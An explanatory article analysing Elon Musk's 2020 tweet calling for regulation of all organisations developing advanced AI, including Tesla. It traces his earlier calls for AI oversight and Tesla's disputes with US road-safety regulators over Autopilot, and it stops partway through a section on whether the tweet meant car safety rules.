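# Elon Musk's 2020 tweet that AI developers, including Tesla, should be regulated

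## The tweet of 17 February 2020 and the thread around it

On 17 February 2020 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter: "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla". He was responding to a critical magazine profile of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco that he had helped found in 2015 and whose board he had left in 2018. He posted a few other tweets before and after it, most of them about OpenAI. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and by 2026 he was arguing for light regulation. Whether that contradicts the 2020 tweet depends a good deal on what the tweet meant.

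### OpenAI before the tweet

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity without needing to earn a return. According to a TechCrunch story reproduced at length in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says All Advanced AI Development Should Be Regulated*, he described it at the time as an alternative to sitting on the sidelines or encouraging regulatory oversight. He was already asking for regulation by then, so OpenAI was never strictly a substitute for it. But both were responses to the same worry, and if he lost faith in OpenAI, he could still push for regulation.

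The founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion. Some later accounts, including Brown's *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'*, wrongly credit Musk with the whole sum. OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published those numbers while Musk was suing it, but they fit the roughly $133 million in contributions it reported in its tax filings for 2016 to 2020.

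Donations on that scale could not pay for the computing power the founders came to think they needed. In 2017 emails that OpenAI has since published, Musk wanted to find the cheapest way to stop computing power from being a constraint, and Sutskever saw reason to think that human-level AI could be built with hardware costing less than $10 billion. Merging with Tesla was one way to find the money, but the merger did not happen, and Musk left the board. The public explanation was that Tesla's own AI work created a conflict of interest. A year later Musk added that he had disagreed with some of the OpenAI team's plans.

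Much of the 2020 coverage gives the wrong date for Musk's departure from OpenAI. Holmes, in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found*, Potoroaca, in *Elon Musk*, and Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns that all A.I. must be regulated, even at Tesla* (2020) all give February 2019, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk* (2020) gives February 2017. He left in February 2018. OpenAI (2025) said in a motion for summary judgment in Musk's lawsuit that his resignation took effect on 21 February 2018, and Brown also gave the correct month in 2020. The 2019 date probably comes from Musk's second explanation, posted in February 2019.

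In March 2019, a year after Musk left, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, a for-profit arm that limits investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of it. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* explained that investors could take out up to 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. A company that reached that limit would be an exceptional success even in Silicon Valley. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

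Musk already knew all of this in February 2020. Altman had sent him a draft of the press release about the for-profit arm, and according to OpenAI, Musk replied asking him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it. Musk also contributed indirectly to OpenAI's rent until September 2020. The motion is one party's argument, but Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified at the 2026 trial, and Courthouse News also reported that Musk funded OpenAI and paid for office space through 2020. When he wrote the tweet, Musk was therefore a former director and still a minor backer of OpenAI, and he ran a company whose AI teams competed with OpenAI's.

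Musk was responding to Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), in MIT Technology Review. Hao had spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people. She found a gap between the company's public claims and how it worked in private, and concluded that competitiveness and the pressure for funding had eroded its "founding ideals of transparency, openness, and collaboration". She described employees who were preoccupied with secrecy and the company's image, and whose pay depended partly on how well they followed its charter. *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), in The Next Web, pointed out that she did not dismiss the mission itself. Opinion among AI researchers was mixed. Subbarao Kambhampati, a past president of the field's main scientific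 association who had himself criticized OpenAI, thought the piece had the tone of a hit job without a revelation to justify it.

### The thread

Musk sided with Hao. He began by tweeting "OpenAI should be more open imo" (in my opinion), which The Next Web took as a reply to Hao. Brown saw this as a change of tone, since Musk had congratulated OpenAI in August 2018 when its software beat human players at a video game.

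Musk then wrote that he did not control OpenAI and had "only very limited insight" into what it was doing. On safety, he added, his confidence in Dario Amodei was "not high". Amodei, a former Google researcher, was then OpenAI's research director and led both the teams that built AI systems and those that tried to make them safe. He later co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic, and in 2026 Musk endorsed him. In 2020 Musk gave no reason for his low opinion, and Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* described it as surprising because the profile was somewhat positive. If his insight into OpenAI was very limited, Musk was also poorly placed to judge Amodei on safety, unless he was relying on what he had seen before he left.

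Musk then posted the tweet on regulation, and another user asked whether individual governments or global organisations such as the United Nations should do the regulating. Musk's full reply was "Both". Potoroaca described this as a call for regulation by governments and the UN, which slightly overstates the reply, since the UN was the questioner's example.

Musk later replied to a tweet from July 2019, the month of the Microsoft deal. A user called Smerity had asked whether OpenAI was shifting towards a for-profit model and using the goodwill it had earned as a nonprofit to do so. "Unfortunately, I must agree that these are reasonable concerns", Musk wrote.

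Reports disagree about the day of the regulation tweet, with some giving Tuesday. The tweet's own number settles it. Twitter builds each number from the time of posting, counted in milliseconds from a starting point in November 2010, and then adds 22 binary digits that identify the machine and the tweet's place in the queue. Dividing by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder strips those digits off again:

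- The tweet's number is 1229546793811226627, and dividing it by 4,194,304 gives 293,146,799,519 milliseconds.
- Adding Twitter's starting point, 1,288,834,974,657, gives 1,581,981,774,176 milliseconds since the beginning of 1970, the zero point of most computer clocks.
- That is 23:22:54 on 17 February 2020 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

Musk posted the tweet on regulation at 3:22 on Monday afternoon in California, when it was early Monday evening in New York and already Tuesday in Paris and Berlin. The time difference may fully explain the disagreement over the date. It would also explain why Brown dated the "reasonable concerns" reply to Monday while Digital Trends reproduced it with the date 18 February. If that date follows UTC, Musk posted the reply at least 37 minutes after the tweet on regulation, and it was still Monday where he and OpenAI were.

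### The wording

Musk wrote "all orgs", which is wider than "companies". The term covers nonprofits, universities and government laboratories, but not individuals working alone. It also covers OpenAI however one classifies it, since OpenAI had become half charity and half business.

The verb "developing" matters more, since Musk could have written of organisations "selling" or "using" AI. A government can regulate a car with AI in it like any other car, by setting rules for the finished product. A rule for developers would extend to the research and training that come before there is a product. On a literal reading, then, Musk was asking for more than the safety rules that Tesla already faced as a carmaker. He may not have chosen his words that carefully in a tweet, but this is the natural reading in a thread about a research laboratory with few products.

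No one in the thread defined "advanced AI". On Slashdot, one reader asked what would count as AI, and another predicted that as soon as such a law passed, every company would declare that it was only doing basic search and pattern matching. A third argued that Tesla's driver assistance was nothing special, just a neural network for recognising objects and an algorithm for plotting a route. Musk evidently disagreed with the third, and his mention of Tesla is the only clue in the tweet to where he would have drawn the line. If Tesla's software of early 2020 was advanced AI, the term covered much more than machines with human-level intelligence. The headlines in Digital Trends and The Next Web both dropped "advanced" and changed "should" to "must".

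Musk did not name a regulator, rule or penalty, and his reply "Both" added only that regulation should be national and international. In 2017 he had been more specific, asking for an agency that would study the industry before proposing any rules, but the tweet does not mention that sequence. His wording is broad enough to cover either a licence for every large training run or a duty to file a short annual report.

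This vagueness limits what anyone can later prove with the tweet. A person who holds the view Musk expressed in 2020 can still oppose a particular AI bill, or nearly all of them, by arguing that they set the wrong rules. But he cannot consistently hold that AI developers need no government rules at all, or that the rules should apply to every laboratory except his own. The tweet rules out the second position most clearly, because "including Tesla" is its only concrete commitment.

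### Reactions in 2020

John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, had recently turned to AI research. He raised a practical objection, asking whether cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would need government approval to offer larger clusters of machines. Press accounts of the thread, including those by Brown and Digital Trends, record no answer from Musk.

Musk's tweet did not address how a regulator would observe AI development, and a regulator can hardly see code on a private computer. One Slashdot reader argued that nobody can tell what a lone programmer is building without constant surveillance, but that monitoring gets easier once a developer has to pay a team of researchers and buy time on costly equipment. Large computing clusters are the obvious place to look. Carmack worried that monitoring them would mean officials deciding who may use a general-purpose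 tool. Musk's phrase "all orgs developing advanced AI" is compatible with such a regime but does not require it.

Other critics doubted his motives. Futurism remarked that industries often ask for rules in the hope that government regulators will then leave them alone. Readers on Slashdot suspected instead that Musk wanted heavy regulation, because new companies could not afford to comply. The rules would then protect established firms like his, particularly if those firms helped to write them. One reader added that if anything later went wrong, Musk could say he had asked for help, and that he would also get free good publicity.

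These suspicions conflict, since one is that Musk was avoiding regulation and the other is that he was using it. The thread gives little support to either. A company hoping to shut out competitors would normally push for a specific requirement that it could meet and they could not, and Musk proposed none. It was also not obvious that Tesla would benefit from rules on AI development in 2020, when it was staking much of its future on self-driving software. The remark about cost is harder to dismiss, because volunteering Tesla for regulation placed no burden on the company as long as no legislature was about to act.

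Futurism also credited Musk with being more substantial and effective than most in calling for AI regulation, citing his stand on autonomous weapons. It left open whether the tweet would have any effect on other companies, or on Tesla and OpenAI.

OpenAI kept quiet in public, and neither its representatives nor Musk's immediately answered Holmes's request for comment. Altman, by then chief executive, emailed the staff, according to *Empire of AI*, Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI. He told them that the profile was bad for the company but not catastrophic, and he accepted as fair the criticism that OpenAI's image no longer matched reality. He was most troubled that someone had leaked internal documents to Hao. He thought Musk's attack on Amodei was wrong, though mild compared with other things Musk had said, and planned to suggest that the two men meet. The parts of the email that Hao reports cover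 the leak, the company's messaging and Amodei, but do not mention Musk's call for regulation.

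## What Musk asked governments to do about AI before 2020

Musk had been asking for AI regulation for more than five years when he posted the tweet. Most of his requests were brief remarks in interviews or on Twitter. He explained his reasons at length only in the summer of 2017, when he also came closest to describing the regulator, which the 2020 tweet does not specify.

### A call for oversight and a postponed letter

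On 24 October 2014 Musk took audience questions at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science (2014) reported that he guessed AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to summoning a demon. A fuller quotation published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge shows that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at both the national and the international level. He did not say what the overseers would do.

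Musk says he took the same request to President Barack Obama. He tweeted in April 2023 that he had used his only private meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation instead of promoting Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*, reported the tweet and mentioned a February 2015 dinner in San Francisco, which may not be the meeting Musk meant. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, the filing that opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI, dated the meeting to 2015 and added that Obama understood the dangers but "regulation never came". Both accounts are Musk's own, from eight or nine years later, and neither specifies what rules he proposed.

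The evidence is better for a letter that he and Altman planned in 2015. According to the complaint, Altman suggested in March that they draft an open letter to the US government about AI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, heard about it and wrote to Musk in April. Musk replied that good regulation might speed up AI in the long run. He argued that without oversight to reassure the public, an AI might cause great harm and the public might then demand a ban on research. This argument implies that regulation also protects AI developers, a point he emphasized much less later.

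Five days after writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of an AI ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk was invited to join and offered to host the meeting at SpaceX. He says he concluded afterwards that the board was a façade meant to slow regulation. If he remembers this correctly, he already distrusted at least one AI company's attempt to supervise itself.

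In an email of 24 June 2015, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman set out his plan for the laboratory that became OpenAI. He suggested holding back "the regulation letter" until the laboratory was under way, and said he was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory. Musk answered "Agree on all". He was replying to a long message, so he may not have given the letter much thought, but he did accept a delay.

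Musk's lawyers quoted that reply in the complaint without the passage about the letter. They wrote that the letter came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including Musk's and the physicist Stephen Hawking's. This is probably a mistake, because the description fits an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, first published in January 2015, before Altman had approached Musk. That letter asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial, not for regulation. The letter that Musk and Altman planned may never have appeared.

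### July 2017: the case for acting early

On 15 July 2017 Musk addressed the National Governors Association, which represents US state governors, in Providence, Rhode Island. He was critical of regulation in general, so he had to explain why AI was an exception. In The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, he complained that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them, and recalled old rules that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of a car. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that his private meetings with two governors touched on allowing manufacturers to sell directly to consumers, which was how Tesla sold its cars.

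Musk said that normally bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later the government sets up a regulatory agency despite industry opposition. He considered this bad but survivable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because a faulty product hurts some people without threatening society as a whole. He argued that AI put civilization itself at risk and that it would be too late by the time governments reacted, so they had to be "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive".

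This argument depends on society being unable to recover from the first serious AI disaster, a claim Musk asserted but did little to support. His main example was an imaginary AI with the goal of maximizing the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence stocks, hacks an airline's routing system to send a passenger jet over a war zone, and tips off the forces below that an enemy aircraft is approaching. A war started this way would be terrible, but governments could still write rules after most wars. The example works better as an answer to people who pictured the danger as robots in the street, since this AI does its damage by manipulating information.

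### July 2017: the argument from competition

Musk also argued that companies could not be relied on to slow down by themselves. He told the governors that if a company does not race to build AI, a competitor that does will "crush" it. Shareholders will also ask managers why they are not moving faster, so even careful managers end up racing.

Game theorists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every company would prefer that they all take time over safety rather than all rush. Each company still gains by rushing, because it gets ahead of careful competitors and avoids falling behind those that rush. So they all rush, and a voluntary promise does not help much because each has a reason to break it. A regulator can change this by holding everyone back at once, so that no company falls behind by being careful. Musk wanted regulators to order a pause "for all the teams in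 the game" and let them continue once the regulators were convinced that it was safe.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as drug regulators do with a new medicine, and is stricter than anything in the 2020 tweet. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, found it notable that Musk called so forcefully for government intervention, given that people sometimes associated him with the anti-regulation wing of Silicon Valley.

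The proposal also works only if the regulator has authority over all the teams. No state governor had that authority, and a federal agency could not restrain a laboratory in China. Musk predicted that AI companies would threaten to move there, and replied that Boeing had not moved to China to escape aviation rules. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that American companies would leave, but it does not address Chinese companies, which would keep racing while their American competitors waited. Musk's argument about competition applies to countries as well as companies. The international oversight he had mentioned at MIT would have been the natural remedy, but he did not propose it to the governors.

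### Insight before oversight

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said that if someone had described a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would have wanted to ban it, and there would be no natural gas. He asked what policymakers could do besides telling companies to slow down.

Musk answered that the government did not even have insight into AI yet. He said it should set up a standard regulatory agency that would first find out what AI developers were doing, then make rules for public safety once it understood the situation. GeekWire compared the idea to a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration", modeled on the agency that regulates aviation.

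Musk returned to the point on 2 August, on Tesla's earnings call with investors. When an analyst joked about whether AI or autonomous vehicles were harder, Musk replied that he was "terrified of AI" (*TSLA Q2 2017 Earnings Call*, Tesla, 2017). He said that anything that is a risk to the public deserves at least insight from the government, and that "insight is different from oversight". He wanted the government to understand what was going on before deciding which rules were appropriate. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, read this as an attempt to tone down his message after the reaction to his July speech. Musk also told the investors that AI had great benefits and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing it.

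This is compatible with the pause he had described in July. The pause would be part of oversight, so an agency would order one only after it had learned enough to judge whether a system was safe. The sequence also answers Ducey, since the agency would learn about AI before anyone wrote rules. But learning takes time, and Musk thought time was short, so he wanted the agency set up immediately.

Musk did not discuss how an agency would gain this insight, which would itself have required legal powers. Companies keep much of their research secret, so an agency that could only ask questions would have learned only what they chose to tell it. It would probably have needed the power to demand reports or inspect laboratories, and staff who could understand the findings.

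He also did not say what should happen if the agency investigated and found little to worry about. He expected the opposite, telling the governors that once people were aware, they would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". But on the reasoning he gave in August, the rules depend on what the government learns, so a government could do everything he asked for on the earnings call and still decide that AI needed few rules or none.

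Later that month, Musk made a simpler argument. *AI Poses 'Vastly More Risk Than North Korea'* (Segarra, 2017) reported his tweet that nobody likes being regulated, but that cars, planes, food and drugs are regulated because they endanger the public, and AI should be too. In July he had stressed how AI differed from those products. The two claims are compatible, because AI can endanger the public as those products do, which is a reason to regulate it, and the differences he stressed are a reason to start early. Musk also signed a joint letter to the United Nations that August, which Inverse mentions briefly, but it concerned autonomous weapons rather than AI development in general.

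### Objections from Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had been dismissing Musk's fears since at least 2016. That April a New York Times journalist sent Musk's office some of Zuckerberg's remarks, which the email archive reproduces. Zuckerberg had called the fears "hysterical" and said that machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up". He considered an AI catastrophe much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. Musk wrote back to his aide that every powerful technology is double-edged, and that it was wise to be cautious and prevent any one company or person from controlling AI. He gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI and did not mention regulation.

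Zuckerberg criticized Musk again after the governors' meeting, and Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Both men accepted that AI could go badly wrong if people made serious mistakes, but Zuckerberg thought such mistakes unlikely, while Musk thought competition made them likely enough to need a regulator. Zuckerberg's comparison with disease is also about probability, but a less likely disaster can still deserve more attention if nobody could recover from it.

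Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, objected to the idea that machines would want to take over. In Connecticut Public's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said that people who predict this are projecting. He argued that the desire to dominate comes with testosterone, which AI systems will not have, rather than with intelligence. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which AI wants power, as in many films, but it does not address Musk's example of the share portfolio, in which an AI starts a war to raise the price of its shares. LeCun could have answered that no sensible engineer would give a system that goal and so much freedom, but companies in a race might not be sensible.

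Musk does not seem to have answered LeCun directly. In March 2018 he replied to sceptical experts in general, saying that they are "much less smart than they think they are" and dislike the idea that a machine could be smarter than them (quoted in The Drum, 2018). This is a guess about their motives and does not address LeCun's argument.

### 2018: nuclear weapons and self-driving cars

Musk made that remark at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, where he also said that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes", according to Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*. He argued that nobody would let people build nuclear warheads whenever they liked, so it was insane to leave AI unregulated. He added that he did not normally advocate regulation and oversight.

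The comparison with warheads suggests far stricter controls than Musk asked for. Governments treat warheads as state secrets and do not license companies to sell them. Musk asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight" to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely (quoted in Preliasco, 2018, *Our Last Innovation?*). This condensed his 2017 proposal into one sentence, and "everyone" is similar to "all orgs" in the later tweet.

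Less than two weeks earlier, he had distinguished Tesla's technology from the AI he feared. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had said on a podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker called the first kind of "advanced AI" that people would see. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments*, reported Musk's written reply that a car is narrow AI, whereas general AI has a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function", meaning that its goals are not confined to one task. He made a similar distinction to the audience in Austin, saying that narrow AI would eliminate jobs and improve weapons but that only digital superintelligence was a risk to the species.

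In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his efforts to get AI regulated had come to nothing. His lawyers wrote in the 2024 complaint that his calls "largely fell on deaf ears". When he posted the tweet in 2020, the United States still had no agency of the kind he wanted.

### What the tweet repeated and what it added

Musk had therefore made most of the tweet's points before. In 2018 he had asked for a body to watch everyone developing AI, and his reply that regulation should be both national and international repeated what he had said at MIT in 2014. In 2020 he left out the insight stage and the reasons he had given the governors.

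Musk does not appear to have said before 2020 that AI regulation should cover Tesla, as his tweet did. He came closest in Providence, when he predicted that the companies doing AI, "well most of them, not mine", would "squawk" about regulation. Higgins reported the same words in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. The remark implies that the rules would cover his companies too, but he was promising that they would not complain, and he did not say which companies he meant. He had also told the governors that regulators already supervised Tesla, but as a carmaker.

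Naming Tesla is consistent with Musk's argument from competition, which requires that no team be exempt. Tesla also had the impatient shareholders he warned about, while OpenAI in 2017 was a nonprofit without shareholders. Naming Tesla is harder to reconcile with his answer to Pinker. In 2018 Musk had used the car as his example of AI that was not the real danger, but two years later he counted Tesla among the developers of "advanced AI", Pinker's phrase. He may have changed his mind about Tesla's software, or he may have used "advanced AI" to cover more than the general AI he feared most. The second reading doesn't contradict his earlier position, since he had never said that narrow AI needed no rules.

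## Musk's calls for regulation and Tesla's dealings with regulators, 2020 to 2024

Whatever Musk meant by "advanced AI", Tesla's driver-assistance software was the AI that an American regulator could most easily regulate in 2020. No federal agency was responsible for overseeing laboratories such as OpenAI. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could already set safety standards for cars, investigate defects and order recalls, and these powers also cover a car's software. Over the next four years, Musk kept calling for AI regulation while Tesla disputed many of safety officials' conclusions about its own AI.

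### The Mountain View crash

On 25 February 2020, eight days after the tweet, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) met to determine the cause of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot make rules. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, had died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier. He was using Autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale that goes up to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere.

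The trade magazine ISHN used data from the car to describe the last seconds. About six seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left towards the paved wedge between the highway and an exit. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a car ahead and began accelerating from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that Huang had set. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Huang, who was probably distracted by a phone game, did not brake or steer.

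The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system. It said Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" had contributed. Tesla monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020). The company had blamed Huang, saying the crash could only have happened if he was not watching the road.

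The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had tried to get Tesla to change Autopilot before. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, it asked six carmakers to confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. By February 2021, it had rated the other five companies' responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable, according to its letter to NHTSA (NTSB, 2021). Tesla had replied that such limits were "not applicable" to Autopilot because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The board responded that people are generally bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works, so a carmaker should expect their attention to lapse.

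It also criticized NHTSA for "waiting for problems to occur rather than addressing safety issues proactively". Musk had made almost the same complaint about AI to the governors in 2017, but in this case the proactive approach would have restricted his own product.

Musk was dismissive of the NTSB. In April 2018, after the board removed Tesla from the investigation and Tesla said it had withdrawn, he tweeted that "NHTSA regulates cars, not NTSB, which is an advisory body". He was right about the law, and NHTSA was asking less of Tesla than the NTSB was. NHTSA (2020) told the board that June that it had not found that Autopilot warranted a defect investigation. It also thought it might be impossible to write a standard confining driver-assistance systems to suitable conditions, because the systems differed so much and changed with software updates. American carmakers certify their own compliance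 with federal standards, so no official approves a model before it goes on sale. Beene and Levin (2020) wrote in *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB* that regulators had "guidelines but no firm rules" for systems like Autopilot.

### Crash reports and the Autopilot recall

NHTSA became more active in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report certain crashes that happened while driver-assistance or self-driving software was in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gave them one day to report the most serious crashes. The agency had previously relied on the press, complaints from owners and whatever companies volunteered. The order set no rules for how cars were built, so it was close to what Musk in 2017 had called insight, as opposed to oversight.

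By 15 May 2022 companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). Teslas accounted for 273 of them, or about 70%, according to a letter from two senators published by the Office of U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2022). These counts do not show that Autopilot was more dangerous than its rivals, because some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. NHTSA also did not collect the number of miles driven, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from its data.

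Two people familiar with Tesla executives' thinking told Reuters that the company "despises" NHTSA's crash-reporting requirement and believes the agency's presentation of the data misleads consumers, as reported in KSL's *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes* in December 2024. One of them said that executives had discussed with Musk the need to push for scrapping the requirement, and had concluded that this would take a change of administration. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, with more than a quarter of a billion dollars of help from Musk, Trump's transition team recommended dropping the requirement. Reuters could not determine whether Musk had any part in that recommendation. Fortune later reported that Musk had criticized the requirement as onerous and unfair.

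Tesla's objection to the comparison with other carmakers had some merit, but NHTSA could have corrected the misleading crash count by also collecting mileage. Scrapping the order would have left the agency with less information about every company. Former NHTSA employees told Reuters that the crash reports had been pivotal to the investigations that led to recalls of Tesla's software in 2023.

The largest of those recalls began with an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021 into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and focused on 322 of them, according to AARP. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States. In the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) it filed with NHTSA, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient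 to prevent driver misuse". The National Transportation Safety Board had asked for better driver monitoring six years earlier. Tesla sent out a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver, and suspended drivers from the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

Tesla agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and said it had cooperated fully. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and the fact that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The same document, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), mentioned at least 13 fatal crashes before the recall in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. Tesla had updated almost 99% of the recalled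 cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how well the update worked.

### Calls for a pause and a referee

Musk was much friendlier to regulators when he spoke about AI in general. When an analyst at a Tesla investor event on 1 March 2023 asked whether AI could help the company build cars, Musk turned to the technology's dangers. Mollman reported that he wanted a "regulatory authority or something overseeing A.I. development" to make sure that AI served the public interest. FBC News (2023) contrasted this position with his frequent clashes with securities and road-safety regulators. It also reported that he was recruiting a team to build a competitor to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

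That team became xAI, which Musk incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and announced publicly in July. In between, he signed an open letter, dated 22 March, in which the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

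The letter fits what Musk had told the governors in 2017 about stopping all the teams at once. But a pause would have done him very little harm. xAI was two weeks old and had no model close to GPT-4, so it could have spent the six months hiring people and buying chips while OpenAI paused. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he would accept limits on his own company, though he may well have signed out of conviction.

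In April he called it "good news" that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation, and said AI regulation would matter far more than it seemed to at the time. Schumer invited him to a closed forum on 13 September, together with Altman, Zuckerberg and other technology executives. Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone in the room whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that they had all raised their hands. The question was easy to agree to because it did not mention any particular rule. Musk said afterwards that the industry needed a referee.

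He used the same comparison on 2 November, in a conversation with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at the end of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Regulation "will be annoying, it's true", he said, but "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). The comparison implies an independent regulator with the power to penalize companies. Musk also praised Sunak for inviting China, which had signed the summit's declaration on the risks of AI, and said he had discussed AI safety on a visit there. These remarks partly filled the gap that his 2017 proposal had left about China. Two days later xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, to a small group of users, which gave Musk an AI product of his own that such a regulator could examine.

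### Support for SB 1047

Musk first backed a specific rule that would bind xAI on 26 August 2024, when California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. "This is a tough call", he wrote, but "I think California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". In the same post, he said he had been an advocate for AI regulation for over 20 years (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). His known public calls go back only to October 2014, so he had probably advocated it for about half that time.

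The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused severe harm. The bill did not require a licence or official approval before training, and its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called it "light-touch". Still, its duties would have started before a model was finished, so it would have regulated the development of AI, as the tweet had asked, and not just its sale.

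Quartz described the bill as covering models that cost more than $100 million to develop or that passed a threshold of computing power. The final text required both for a newly trained model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. xAI had just opened a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a rough calculation shows what that meant:

- Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training uses 40% of that, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second.
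- Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^19 gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- That is about 69 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $139 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

So a single month of training at full scale would have brought xAI under the bill. Musk could hardly have been unaware of this.

OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead, while Anthropic gave it cautious support, according to Fortune (2024). Critics such as LeCun feared that it would kill open-source AI. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed backing a law that it disliked. But the bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI, a younger company with less practice at this kind of safety work. The lukewarm wording of his post, with its "probably" and "tough call", also suggests that he had weighed the drawbacks and was not just trying to score a point. The Assembly passed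 the bill two days later, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so xAI never had to comply with it. Still, unlike in 2020, Musk gave his support when a legislature was about to act, and this is the clearest case of his supporting a specific rule likely to bind his own company.

### Did the tweet mean car safety rules?

If "including Tesla" referred to vehicle safety rules, Tesla's disputes with NHTSA would count heavily against Musk. Some evidence supports that reading. Driver assistance was the only AI that Tesla sold widely in February 2020, and there were no firm rules for it, so regulation would have filled a real gap. In 2017 Musk had used the regulation of cars as a model for regulating AI. NHTSA's order on crash reports also covers prototype software, and its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone "developing" vehicle equipment.

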